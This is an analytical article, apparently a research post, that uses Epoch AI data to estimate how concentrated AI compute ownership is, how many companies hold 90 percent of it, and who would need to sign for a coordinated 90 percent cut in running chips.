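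The table changes one input at a time. The last two columns give N90 for smaller owners of 120,000 and 50,000 H100e.

| Change | Top-five share | N90 (120,000) | N90 (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 25 | 46 |
| Google's TPUs at 3.1 million H100e | 70.2% | 26 | 48 |
| Google's TPUs at 4.5 million H100e | 72.2% | 25 | 45 |
| 2.5 million Trainium2 chips instead of 1.4 million | 72.5% | 25 | 45 |
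| Nvidia sold 10% less compute | 72.4% | 22 | 38 |
| Nvidia sold 10% more compute | 70.7% | 29 | 55 |
| Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute 5 points higher | 75.0% | 20 | 32 |
| Same, 5 points lower | 68.0% | 31 | 60 |
| Same, 10 points higher | 78.5% | 14 | 18 |
| Same, 10 points lower | 64.5% | 37 | 74 |
| 660,000 smuggled H100e all owned by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 71.5% | 20 | 33 |
| TPUs count for half as much | 68.3% | 27 | 50 |
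| All chips sold before 2024 retired | 72.3% | 22 | 37 |
| Omitted chips are 10% of world compute, all owned by Meta and Microsoft | 74.4% | 24 | 42 |
| Same, all owned by small companies | 64.4% | 42 | 86 |

The two TPU rows cover Epoch AI's whole 90 percent range for Google's own chips, and across that range N90 changes by one company in one column and three in the other. The Trainium2 row puts Epoch AI's original overestimate back in, and even then N90 hardly changes.

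In every row, the small owners have a fixed size, so extra chips in the tail always mean more companies. In reality, some of those chips would go to existing owners. If Nvidia sold 10 percent more and the unlisted owners grew in proportion, N90 in the first column would be 26 instead of 29.

### Ranges that move together

Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data span about a factor of two, but a figure like 71 percent is less uncertain than that suggests because many of the errors are shared. Epoch AI's warning about comparing two companies' ranges also applies to comparing a group of companies with the rest of the world.

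For example, suppose Nvidia sold between 12 and 16 million H100e and the hyperscalers own exactly 60 percent of them. The hyperscalers then own 7.2 to 9.6 million, and everyone else owns 4.8 to 6.4 million. Both amounts rise and fall with Nvidia's total, so the hyperscalers' share stays at 60 percent. Pairing the bottom of the first range with the top of the second would wrongly put that share at 53 percent, and the opposite pairing would wrongly put it at 67 percent.

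Errors in the split between hyperscalers are linked too, but in the opposite direction. Nvidia's statements show roughly how much the group bought, so if one member bought more, another probably bought less. Epoch AI mostly rules out that Amazon or Google accounted for 5 percent or less of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and doubts that either reached 15 percent. Cutting Amazon's share from 9 to 5 percent and giving the difference to Microsoft would shift roughly 0.4 million H100e. Meta would overtake Amazon for third place, but the top-five share and N90 would not change.

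The cancellation is only partial because CoreWeave's figure is based on its electricity and xAI's on its data centres, so neither rises with the estimate of Nvidia's total sales. Official Chinese purchases are also estimated separately. An error in Nvidia's total is therefore split between the hyperscalers and "Other", which is why N90 changes by three or four companies in the first column of the two Nvidia sales rows. A 10 percent error is plausible, since the sales figures Jensen Huang disclosed imply about 8 percent more computing power than Epoch AI's model.

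Epoch AI publishes the 71 percent figure without a range. It says it omits a range when it has no probabilistic model for a number, and that readers should not take the omission as a sign of certainty.

### The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips

The count depends more on how Nvidia's chips are split between the hyperscalers and everyone else than on any total. Subtracting 4 million H100e for TPUs, 0.9 million for Trainium2 and 0.7 million for Huawei from the world's 20 million leaves 14.4 million, which still includes AMD's chips. Epoch AI describes the unlisted owners' Nvidia chips, which make up most of the 3.2 million H100e in "Other", as roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. That would put Nvidia's total nearer 13 million. Ten percentage points of Nvidia compute is therefore about 1.3 to 1.4 million H100e, and the table uses the higher figure.

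An error of ten points changes the top-five share by seven points, and N90 ranges from 14 to 37 even if every small owner is as big as Tesla. The error also changes the minimum of 12 companies, which assumes that the seven American companies are 2.3 million H100e short of 90 percent. If they own another 1.4 million, the minimum drops to 9.

A ten-point error is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's repeated statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. But that share is itself partly an estimate, because many of the chips reach hyperscalers through server makers and Nvidia has to estimate who the final buyer is. It does so using information including purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, according to its annual filing, which Epoch AI quotes. "About 50 percent" could also mean perhaps 47 to 53 percent. A three-point difference is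 0.4 million H100e, enough to move the count by three to eight companies.

Two of Epoch AI's simplifications have opposite effects on N90. One is the assumption that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue equals their share of revenue from its flagship chips. But about 13 percent of revenue in 2024 came from China, mostly for the weakened H20, which American companies had no reason to buy. If the hyperscalers accounted for 53 percent of all the revenue, they accounted for 61 percent (0.53 / 0.87) of revenue from outside China. Applied to the 2.7 million Hoppers sold that year, the eight-point difference adds about 0.2 million H100e to the hyperscalers' total, enough to lower N90 by one to four companies. The effect is much smaller for 2025, because H20 sales stopped in April.

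Epoch AI also makes the simplifying assumption that hyperscalers buy networking equipment in the same proportion as chips, though it acknowledges that they may buy slightly more because large clusters need more cabling and switches per chip. If networking made up 20 percent of hyperscalers' spending and 16 percent of everyone else's, hyperscalers' share of the chips would be about one percentage point lower than their share of the revenue.

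Nvidia's newer accounts suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of the hyperscalers' share is about right for 2025 or slightly too high. It seems fair to allow for an error of up to five points either way, which puts the top-five share between 68 and 75 percent.

### Smuggled chips change the names in the tail

Moving the smuggled chips from "Other" to China doesn't change the top-five share, provided that none of them came from the five companies' purchases. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia didn't credit any diverted chips to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most of the smuggled hardware seems to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If that assumption is wrong and the whole median estimate of 660,000 H100e has to be subtracted from the hyperscalers' total, their share would fall to about 68 percent.

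The change in N90 depends on who has the chips now. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had bought all 660,000, N90 would drop to 20 or 33. This is unlikely, because brokers described small orders.

If very small buyers have the smuggled chips instead, most of those buyers aren't counted, because the count can leave out 10 percent of the world's compute, or 2 million H100e. But medium-sized companies then hold less compute, so it takes more of them to reach 90 percent. In the illustration where the smaller owners shrink gradually from 120,000 H100e, N90 is 30. It rises to 32 if tiny buyers hold 660,000 H100e, and to 41 if they hold 1.6 million, the top of the range for smuggling. In both cases the extra companies have a few tens of thousands of H100e each. Few companies of that size publish what they own, and buyers of smuggled chips have strong reason not to.

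### Chips sold and chips running

The figures so far cover chips that have been sold, but an emergency cut would apply to chips that are running. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100e were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

If the delay is the same for every company, it makes little difference to the shares, because each company's share of running chips is its share of all chips a quarter or two earlier. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, about one point per quarter, so a one-quarter delay gives them about 70 percent of the running chips and a two-quarter delay about 69 percent.

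Different delays for different owners matter much more. Suppose for simplicity that the hyperscalers had 71 percent of the chips sold at every date:

| Installation time | Hyperscalers running (million H100e) | Others running (million H100e) | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter for everyone | 11.4 | 4.6 | 71% |
| One quarter for hyperscalers, two for others | 11.4 | 3.5 | 76.5% |
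| Two quarters for hyperscalers, one for others | 8.5 | 4.6 | 65% |

A one-quarter difference in delay between the groups therefore matters nearly as much as a ten-point error in the Nvidia split. There is little evidence about which group is faster, apart from CoreWeave's delay, which shrank to weeks during 2025. When a buyer uses a server maker, Nvidia books the sale once the chips reach that maker, so the delay also includes assembly time.

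xAI, whose chips Epoch AI counts mainly once they are running, is a small example of what happens when the methods differ. If xAI really owned 700,000 H100e instead of 550,000, and the difference is now under "Other", N90 would fall from 25 to 24, or from 46 to 43.

Surveys of data centers give a partial check on how many chips are running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. The average site holds half a percent of the world's compute, almost as large a share as Tesla's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. A survey of sites that big can confirm what the largest companies have, but it will mostly miss the smaller owners whose holdings determine N90.

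### Does the unit matter?

Epoch AI measures chips by their 8-bit operations because developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic to train and run models. Switching to 16-bit operations would rarely change the ranking, since most chips do about half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones. Measuring something other than arithmetic can change the ranking a lot.

One alternative is to measure electrical power, which some companies, including CoreWeave and OpenAI, disclose. Suppose one company has 100,000 Hoppers and another has 40,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, they have equal computing power. But a Hopper draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,200, so the first company's chips draw up to 70 megawatts and the second's up to 48. Measured in megawatts, the owner of the older chips has 59 percent of the pair's total instead of half. If small owners have older hardware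 than the hyperscalers, a count in megawatts gives the tail a larger share and raises N90.

Accounting for memory shifts the count the other way, towards owners of new chips. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and less accurate for running finished models, where memory often is. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that takes memory into account, grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than plain computing capacity. On iXBT's mid-2026 figures, Blackwells provide 73 percent of this capacity but half of peak computing power. An owner with no Blackwells would therefore have a share of this capacity only 54 percent (27 / 50) as large as its share of H100e.

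Google would lose the most from such a change, because most of its compute is in TPUs. Even if every TPU counted for half as much, N90 would rise only from 25 to 27, or from 46 to 50, because Google would still be near the top of the list and the world total would shrink along with its holding. The choice of unit affects the ranking of the largest companies more than the number of companies needed to reach 90 percent.

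### Retired, unsold and omitted chips

Leaving retired chips in the count, as Epoch AI does, can't distort it much, because most of the stock is new. According to Epoch AI, the world's compute tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. So about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100e arrived in 2025, 4.9 million in 2024 and only 1.7 million before that. Assuming that every chip from before 2024 is gone is too pessimistic, since the hardware typically lasts three to six years. But even if they were all gone, and the hyperscalers had owned 63 percent of them, the hyperscalers' share of the remaining compute would be 72.3 percent, and N90 would be 22 or 37.

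Nvidia's $21 billion of unsold and undelivered stock is harder to convert into compute. At $20,000 per H100e, roughly what Blackwell systems sell for, it would be about 1 million H100e. But companies normally value stock at what it cost them, and a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At that cost, $21 billion would be 3.3 million B200s, or 8.2 million H100e, which is far too many for a company that sold perhaps 9 million H100e in the whole year. Much of the stock must therefore be parts, unfinished chips and other equipment. Epoch AI also lists the conversion from dollars to chips as a source of uncertainty in its estimates of what chip production uses up. If the stock amounts to 1 million H100e and counts as Nvidia's, Nvidia would own about as much compute as Oracle, and N90 would be 26 or 45.

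The chip lines that Epoch AI leaves out could matter more, depending on who owns them. At Epoch AI's upper limit of 10 percent of the world's compute, they would add 2.2 million H100e to the known 20 million. The chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves hardly affect N90. If small companies owned all the omitted chips, N90 would rise to 42 or 86.

The individual makers look too small for that. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it wrote off $361 million of related inventory in mid-2025 and probably missed the target. Groq, a start-up, told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added to its sales data, sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, equal to only 35,000 H100e. Half a million of Meta's own processors, at a fifth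 of an H100 each, would equal 100,000 H100e, and they may well be weaker than that.

Epoch AI also can't tell whether Amazon deployed 200,000 or a million of its older chips in 2024. The difference is about 160,000 H100e, more than Tesla's whole fleet, but it barely affects N90 because it all belongs to Amazon.

### Two-thirds or 71 percent?

Epoch AI's revisions to the hyperscalers' share give some idea of how much its estimates change. In an earlier post, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Its later figures are 71 percent and 63 percent, respectively.

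Nearly all of the difference comes from a million H100e of Oracle's chips that were counted twice until Epoch AI corrected the error on 15 April 2026. Dividing by a total that is 5 percent too large turns 71 percent into 67.6 percent and 63 percent into 60 percent. These results are consistent with both old figures, although the Epoch AI changelog doesn't mention the headline share.

Epoch AI's announcement of the ownership data is dated 6 April, nine days before the correction, yet it already included the figure "over 70%". Epoch AI may have edited the announcement afterwards, or divided by the total in its separate sales data, which didn't contain the double counting.

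The mistake left the hyperscalers' own holdings unchanged and was entirely in the tail, where errors change the count most. With the extra million under "Other", N90 would have been 33 or 64 instead of 25 or 46. The mistake moved the headline share by three or four points but the count by 8 to 18 companies, several times the effect of Epoch AI's entire range for TPUs.

### Which errors matter most

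Ranked by how much they could plausibly move N90, the sources of error come out roughly like this:

1. The size of the smaller owners. Going from 120,000 to 50,000 H100e adds 21 companies, and hardly any of these owners publish a figure.
2. The split of Nvidia's chips between the hyperscalers and everyone else. A five-point error moves N90 by five or six companies if the small owners are large, and by 14 if they aren't.
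3. Differences in installation time. These would rank above the Nvidia split if the gap between the two groups were a full quarter, but nobody has shown that there is a gap, and they don't affect a count of chips sold.
4. Chips missing from the tail, or in the wrong hands within it. A million H100e would matter a great deal, but the omitted makers seem too small to supply it, and smuggling changes N90 by only a couple of companies at its median estimate.
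5. Nvidia's total sales, the unit and retired chips, each worth about two to four companies when the small owners are as big as Tesla.
6. The totals for TPUs and Trainium, worth three companies at most.

The top two estimates could be wrong at once. If the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute is five percentage points higher than estimated and the smaller owners have 120,000 H100e each, N90 is 20. If the share is five points lower and the smaller owners have 50,000 H100e each, N90 is 60.

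## Is ownership becoming more or less concentrated?

Ownership became more concentrated until the end of 2025, but smaller buyers have been catching up since. The five hyperscalers' share of world compute rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. In 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew much faster than its sales to hyperscalers, so the number of companies it takes to account for 90 percent of world compute (N90) has probably risen.

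### The rise to 71 percent

Epoch AI starts its series in 2024 because its records of Google's TPUs begin in 2023, and totals based on less than a year of data are unstable. The figures it published before its April 2026 correction were lower but showed a similar rise.

Nvidia said large cloud companies accounted for roughly 45 percent of its data-centre revenue in mid-2024 and about 50 percent a year later, which supports the trend towards concentration. But part of the rise in Epoch AI's estimates comes from judgement calls, such as raising Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue from 11 to 13 percent on little evidence.

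China's share probably fell. Chinese companies officially owned 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5.6 percent of the world total. A year earlier they had perhaps 0.48 million out of 6.7 million, or about 7 percent. The 2024 figure for China is rough and assumes that in 2025 Huawei sold all its 910C chips and a quarter of its 910Bs, and Nvidia sold a third of its H20s. China's compute more than doubled, but the world's tripled. Smuggled chips would raise both percentages, and China's share would not have fallen if more than about four fifths of them arrived in 2025, which is possible.

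### Why shares can change in a year

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Two-thirds of the year-end stock was therefore less than a year old, and a company's rank depended mostly on what it had bought that year.

Suppose the world has 100 chips, of which company A owns 6 and company B owns 1. Over the next year, buyers add 200 chips, of which A buys 6 and B buys 8. A now has 12 of the 300 chips, or 4 percent, and B has 9, or 3 percent. A's share has fallen by a third even though it doubled its number of chips, and B has grown from a sixth of A's size to three quarters of it.

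In general, if the stock grows by a factor $g$ and a company buys a share $m$ of the new chips, its share of the stock changes from $s$ to

$$s' = \frac{s + (g-1)\,m}{g}$$

The same formula can be used to estimate how much of the new compute the hyperscalers bought. If their share of the stock rose steadily, it was about 66 percent at the end of 2024. To reach 71 percent while the stock tripled, they must have bought about 73 percent of the compute sold in 2025. If they bought 73 percent again in 2026 and the stock tripled again, their share would rise to 72 or 73 percent. If they bought only 60 percent, it would fall to 64 percent, erasing nearly all the gains of the previous two years.

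Epoch AI expected growth in 2026 to be similar to 2025's. It has since measured growth of 2.6 times a year, which is a little slower but still fast enough for a year's purchases to exceed the existing stock.

### What favours the largest companies

The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had predicted in February. The trend points to $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. To reach $770 billion, the companies would have to average about $205 billion in each of the last three quarters of 2026.

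AI chips have also historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending that grows 1.7 times buys roughly 2.2 times as much compute. But this raises the hyperscalers' share only if everyone else's purchases grow more slowly. The spending growth may also be hard to sustain, since capital spending already takes up most of these companies' operating profits.

Custom chips have done more to concentrate ownership. The five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of the compute from Nvidia chips but 71 percent of all compute, largely because Google and Amazon kept all the TPUs and Trainium chips. Without the 4.9 million H100e of TPUs and Trainium2 chips, the hyperscalers would own 9.4 million of the remaining 15.1 million H100e, or 62 percent, which is about nine points less. This effect will weaken if Google's chips start going to other owners.

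Bulk discounts matter less. If hyperscalers got a 10 percent discount and spent as much with Nvidia as small cloud companies did, they would get 52.6 percent of the chips the two groups bought, instead of 50 percent.

### Nvidia's other customers are growing faster

Nvidia's results for the quarter ending January 2026 showed the first sign of a change. Data-centre revenue grew 22 percent from the previous quarter, and the company said customers other than the hyperscalers had led the growth. The hyperscalers' share fell to slightly over half, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the five companies to 53 percent for that quarter.

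The shift has since grown much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that in the quarter ending October 2026, Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was 71 percent higher than a year earlier, about the same as the growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending. Revenue from its other data-centre customers rose 195 percent. Working backwards from those growth rates gives the October 2025 figures in the table, which add up to the $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue that NVIDIA (2025) announced.

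| Quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue | Other data-centre revenue | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026, revised | $42.2 billion | about $20 billion | 68% |
| July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

The two October figures come from the same set of results, so a change in Nvidia's categories is unlikely to explain the 13-point fall. The share rose slightly in the latest quarter, but Nvidia doesn't seem to expect a return to the old split. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in August that the other customers would make up about half of the data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026).

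Nvidia has reason to encourage the growth of neoclouds, since some of its biggest buyers design competing chips. It invests in neoclouds, and by late 2026 it also had $32 billion of agreements with them. Under these agreements, Nvidia earns money from selling the hardware and then takes a share of the rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

State-backed projects add more buyers. They accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and some of the next ones are large. South Korea's national programme calls for 260,000 Blackwell chips, or about 650,000 H100e, and two machines planned for Argonne, an American government laboratory, would have a total of 110,000 Blackwell chips. In July 2026, Air Street Press listed roughly 80 percent of the newest Blackwell systems it tracks as only announced. Much of this compute will therefore come too late for a count at the end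 of the year.

Nvidia's split doesn't show how many companies the $47.5 billion came from. CoreWeave is one of them. If most of the money came from a few companies like it, the hyperscalers could lose share without N90 rising much.

### Is Anthropic buying its own chips?

Anthropic looked likely to become a major owner in 2026, when Broadcom planned to supply it with 1 GW of TPUs. At about 1,700 watts per installed chip, that is roughly 590,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. If the world's stock triples again, to 60 million H100e, those chips would make up only a little over 2 percent of it. A year earlier, Oracle's 1.1 million H100e made up 5.5 percent of the world's stock.

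It now appears that Anthropic won't own these chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a separate company, AI XPV Platform, that borrows from investors, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW. Anthropic's lease payments go towards the debt and its interest, and the racks serve as collateral. Broadcom guarantees part of the debt and, if Anthropic stops paying, can lease the racks itself or have them sold.

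Public reports don't show how much of the gigawatt had arrived by late 2026. Deliveries may have begun in January, and Epoch AI put a loose upper limit of 250 MW on the first quarter of deliveries. Racks were being installed by August. The lenders expected to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. If the stages are equal and began in mid-2026, about six would be complete by December, enough for roughly 0.5 million H100e. That would be slower than analysts at Mizuho expected. According to Tom's Hardware, they forecast that Broadcom would record $21 billion of revenue from Anthropic in 2026, the value of Anthropic's original orders.

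Later deliveries could be much larger. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026) reported about 3.5 GW more from 2027. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, says Broadcom has since put Anthropic's demand at 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Even if the chips were no more efficient than the TPUv7, 5 GW would be about 7 million H100e, more than Google owned at the end of 2025.

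Anthropic seems to want to lease this hardware too. Its IPO prospectus shows that it has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, according to a Reuters story cited in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). The Broadcom loan could cover about a third of that. Anthropic's TPU and GPU contracts total $800 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

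The leases make owners harder to count. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, but AI XPV Platform is a financing vehicle with no cloud business. Its backers describe the first deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of hardware through 2028, for AI laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI. At 1.4 million H100e per gigawatt, 20 GW would be 28 million H100e, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Counting the platform as one owner would make it one of the largest in the world and lower N90, while crediting the chips to the laboratories that lease them would divide the hardware among several companies.

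### Has OpenAI begun to own chips?

There is no sign that OpenAI owned a significant number of chips by late 2026. In September, Epoch AI still said that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used.

OpenAI has contracts for 26 GW of compute: 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of a chip it is developing with Broadcom. The first gigawatt of AMD chips was due in the second half of 2026, and the Broadcom chip had not shipped in volume by July. A contract for capacity also doesn't make OpenAI the owner. At a planned campus in Ohio, for example, OpenAI will be a tenant under 20-year leases, with Nvidia providing $105 billion of credit support for the project.

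OpenAI's Broadcom chip is the one it is most likely to own, since Google and Amazon own the chips they design. But the AI XPV platform is meant to serve OpenAI as well, so OpenAI may end up leasing even chips of its own design.

### Will N90 rise or fall?

N90 will probably rise during 2026, because the largest owners' share seems to be falling and few newcomers are big enough to offset the decline.

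Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. The hyperscalers might add another 7 million H100e of their own chips, a guess based on Broadcom's shipments of 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter. Ignoring smaller chip makers, the world's stock would then grow from 20 million to roughly 50 million H100e.

Nvidia's hyperscale category includes all five hyperscalers and probably other customers. If the latest quarters are typical, the category accounts for about 56 percent of Nvidia's output, so the five bought at most that much. In the January 2026 quarter, the revised category made up 68 percent of revenue, while Epoch AI put the five companies' share at 53 percent. If that ratio still holds, their share is now about 44 percent. With 44 to 56 percent of Nvidia's output, they would own 63 to 68 percent of world compute at the end of 2026, down from 71 percent.

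CoreWeave and xAI are growing fast but won't catch up with the largest owners. CoreWeave expects to double its power capacity to about 1.7 GW during 2026, which would bring it to around 1.6 million H100e. xAI aims to expand Colossus 2 to 1.4 million H100e and has another 300,000 at Colossus 1. If both meet these targets, their combined share of the world's AI compute will be 6.6 percent, slightly less than the 7 percent they had at the end of 2025.

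The three largest Chinese companies owned about 2.5 percent, based on the middle estimate for each. If that share stays the same, which is a simplification because ByteDance has raised its budget sharply, all ten companies would own 72 to 77 percent, compared with 81 percent a year earlier.

| Average share of each remaining owner | N90, end of 2025 | N90, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (Tesla's share in 2025) | 25 | about 30–40 |
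| 0.25% | 46 | about 60–80 |

The main reason to doubt this is that Nvidia's growth outside the hyperscalers may have created some very large new owners. Five newcomers with a million H100e each would together have 10 percent of the world's compute. In the first row of the table, that would bring N90 down to between 20 and 29, so it might not rise. AI XPV Platform, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and Nscale could each become that large eventually, but it seems unlikely that there will be five such companies by the end of 2026, because so few of the announced systems are running. They may well appear in 2027 and 2028, and N90 could then fall again.

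Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners series is the best source for tracking changes in concentration, especially the share it lists under "Other", which was 16 percent at the end of 2025. A rise would mean that the named companies' combined share had fallen, although N90 can't be calculated from the series until Epoch AI divides that category among its owners. Nvidia's quarterly split between hyperscale and other customers comes out sooner, but it leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If Google and Amazon expand their own chips fast enough, the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute could grow even as their share of Nvidia's sales falls.

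## Who would have to sign for a 90 percent cut to happen?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon would all have to sign, and almost certainly Meta too, because a 90 percent cut fails if any single owner with more than 10 percent of the world's AI compute stays out. Those four and Oracle could cut at most 71 percent by themselves, so 20 or more smaller owners would probably have to join them. No agreement between AI companies so far commits anyone to switching off chips, and the signers of the latest agreement own about 39 percent of the world's compute.

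### How big a cut the signatories can deliver

If a signatory owns a share $s_i$ of world compute and switches off a fraction $f_i$ of it, the total cut is the sum over all signatories:

$$\text{cut} = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + s_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own 54.5 percent of the world's compute. If Google switched off all of its share, Microsoft 80 percent and Amazon half, the world total would fall by only $25 \times 1 + 17 \times 0.8 + 12.5 \times 0.5$, or about 45 percent.

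To cut the world's compute by 90 percent, companies that own exactly 90 percent of it would have to switch off every chip. N90, the smallest number of owners that hold 90 percent, is therefore enough signatories only if they all shut down completely. If each signatory keeps 5 percent of its compute running, for instance to serve hospitals or defend computer networks, the signatories need to own 90 / 0.95, or 94.7 percent, of the world's compute. In the illustration where the smaller owners start at Tesla's size and each is a little smaller than the last, that raises the number of companies from 30 to 50. If each signatory keeps 10 percent running, every owner in the world has to sign.

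One way to judge a smaller cut is to ask how much recent growth it would undo. If the world's compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, switching off a fraction $c$ of it takes the running total back to where it was $t$ years earlier:

$$t = \frac{\ln\big(1/(1-c)\big)}{\ln g}$$

The table uses $g = 3$, the growth in 2025.

| Who switches everything off | Cut | Years of growth undone |
|---|---|---|
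| The five hyperscalers | 71% | 1.1 |
| The seven largest American owners | 78.5% | 1.4 |
| Those seven and all Chinese owners, without smuggled chips | 84% | 1.7 |
| Owners of 90 percent | 90% | 2.1 |
| Owners of 99 percent | 99% | 4.2 |

The actual sales history leads to similar results. A 71 percent cut at the end of 2025 would have left 5.8 million H100e, a little less than the world had a year earlier. A 90 percent cut would have left 2 million, roughly the stock at the start of 2024. Neither cut would have taken AI itself back to those dates, because the models and methods developed since then would still exist.

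Five companies could thus undo a little over half as much growth in compute as the 25 to 50 companies that a 90 percent cut probably requires. Someone who only wants AI to advance more slowly might reasonably accept that. But the five companies' 71 percent cut would divide the world's compute by only 3.4, and Buterin wants to divide it by 10 to 100.

### Who could block it

If everyone else switches off all their chips, an owner can block a 90 percent cut only if it holds more than 10 percent of world compute. If everyone else keeps 5 percent of their chips running, the threshold drops to 5.3 percent, because the signatories must then hold at least 94.7 percent of the total.

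| Owner | Share of world total | Blocks if others switch off everything | Blocks if others keep 5% running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | 17% | yes | yes |
| Amazon | 12.5% | yes | yes |
| Meta | 11.5% | yes, narrowly | yes |
| Oracle | 5.5% | no | yes, narrowly |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | no | no |
| xAI | 2.8% | no | no |
| All Chinese owners, official figures | 5.6% | no | yes, narrowly |
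| Same, with the median estimate of smuggled chips | 9% | no | yes |
| Same, with the high estimate | 14% | yes | yes |

Meta's place on the list is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Meta holds 1.87 to 2.84 million H100e, which is 9.4 to 14.2 percent of a 20 million total. If the low estimate is right, Meta's share is probably closer to 10 percent than 9.4, because Nvidia may have sold fewer chips to everybody, which would make the world total smaller too. But Meta could easily lose its blocking share during 2026 if the hyperscalers' combined share falls as expected.

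Smaller owners can block a 90 percent cut by refusing together if they own more than 10 percent of the compute. Oracle and CoreWeave own 9.75 percent, just under that threshold, and with xAI they own 12.5 percent. The unnamed owners in "Other" hold 16 percent, so a treaty that left them out would fall short of a 90 percent cut even if every company with a published estimate signed it.

If one medium-sized owner refused to sign, the cut could still happen, but many more companies would have to sign. In the illustration where owners' sizes decline gradually, 30 companies are enough if the largest ones all sign. Without xAI it takes 39, and without Oracle it takes 54, because small cloud companies have to make up the difference. The 25 smallest of those 54 together own about as much compute as Oracle.

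No Chinese company owns close to 10 percent of the world's AI compute, but the Chinese government could forbid all of them to take part in a cut, so it makes sense to count them as a group. On official figures, they would need another 880,000 H100e to reach 10 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 220,000 H100e short of that, so Beijing probably couldn't block a 90 percent cut alone at the end of 2025, but it was close. Including the smaller Chinese chip makers that ChinaTalk counts would bring China's share to 9.8 percent under the median smuggling estimate.

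### Could the AI developers sign instead?

Collecting signatures from five AI laboratories would be much easier than collecting them from dozens of owners, but the laboratories don't use enough compute. The estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026 add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (median, H100e) | 90% range | Share of 16 million running | Main owners of the chips |
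|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | xAI |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 38% | |

If all five laboratories stopped using AI chips and nobody else took over the capacity, running compute would fall by 38 percent. Even if each laboratory's use is at the top of its estimated range, the total is 8.8 million H100e, or 55 percent of running compute.

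The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Late growth or cheaper chips may explain some of the gap.

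The computing used by DeepMind and by Meta's laboratory is hard to separate from the rest of their parent companies' computing. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. That split doesn't isolate DeepMind's share, because some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers and some of the rest is used to select advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 46 percent of Google's running chips, but considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. Its estimate for Meta's laboratory, which it says is rough, is 52 percent of Meta's running chips.

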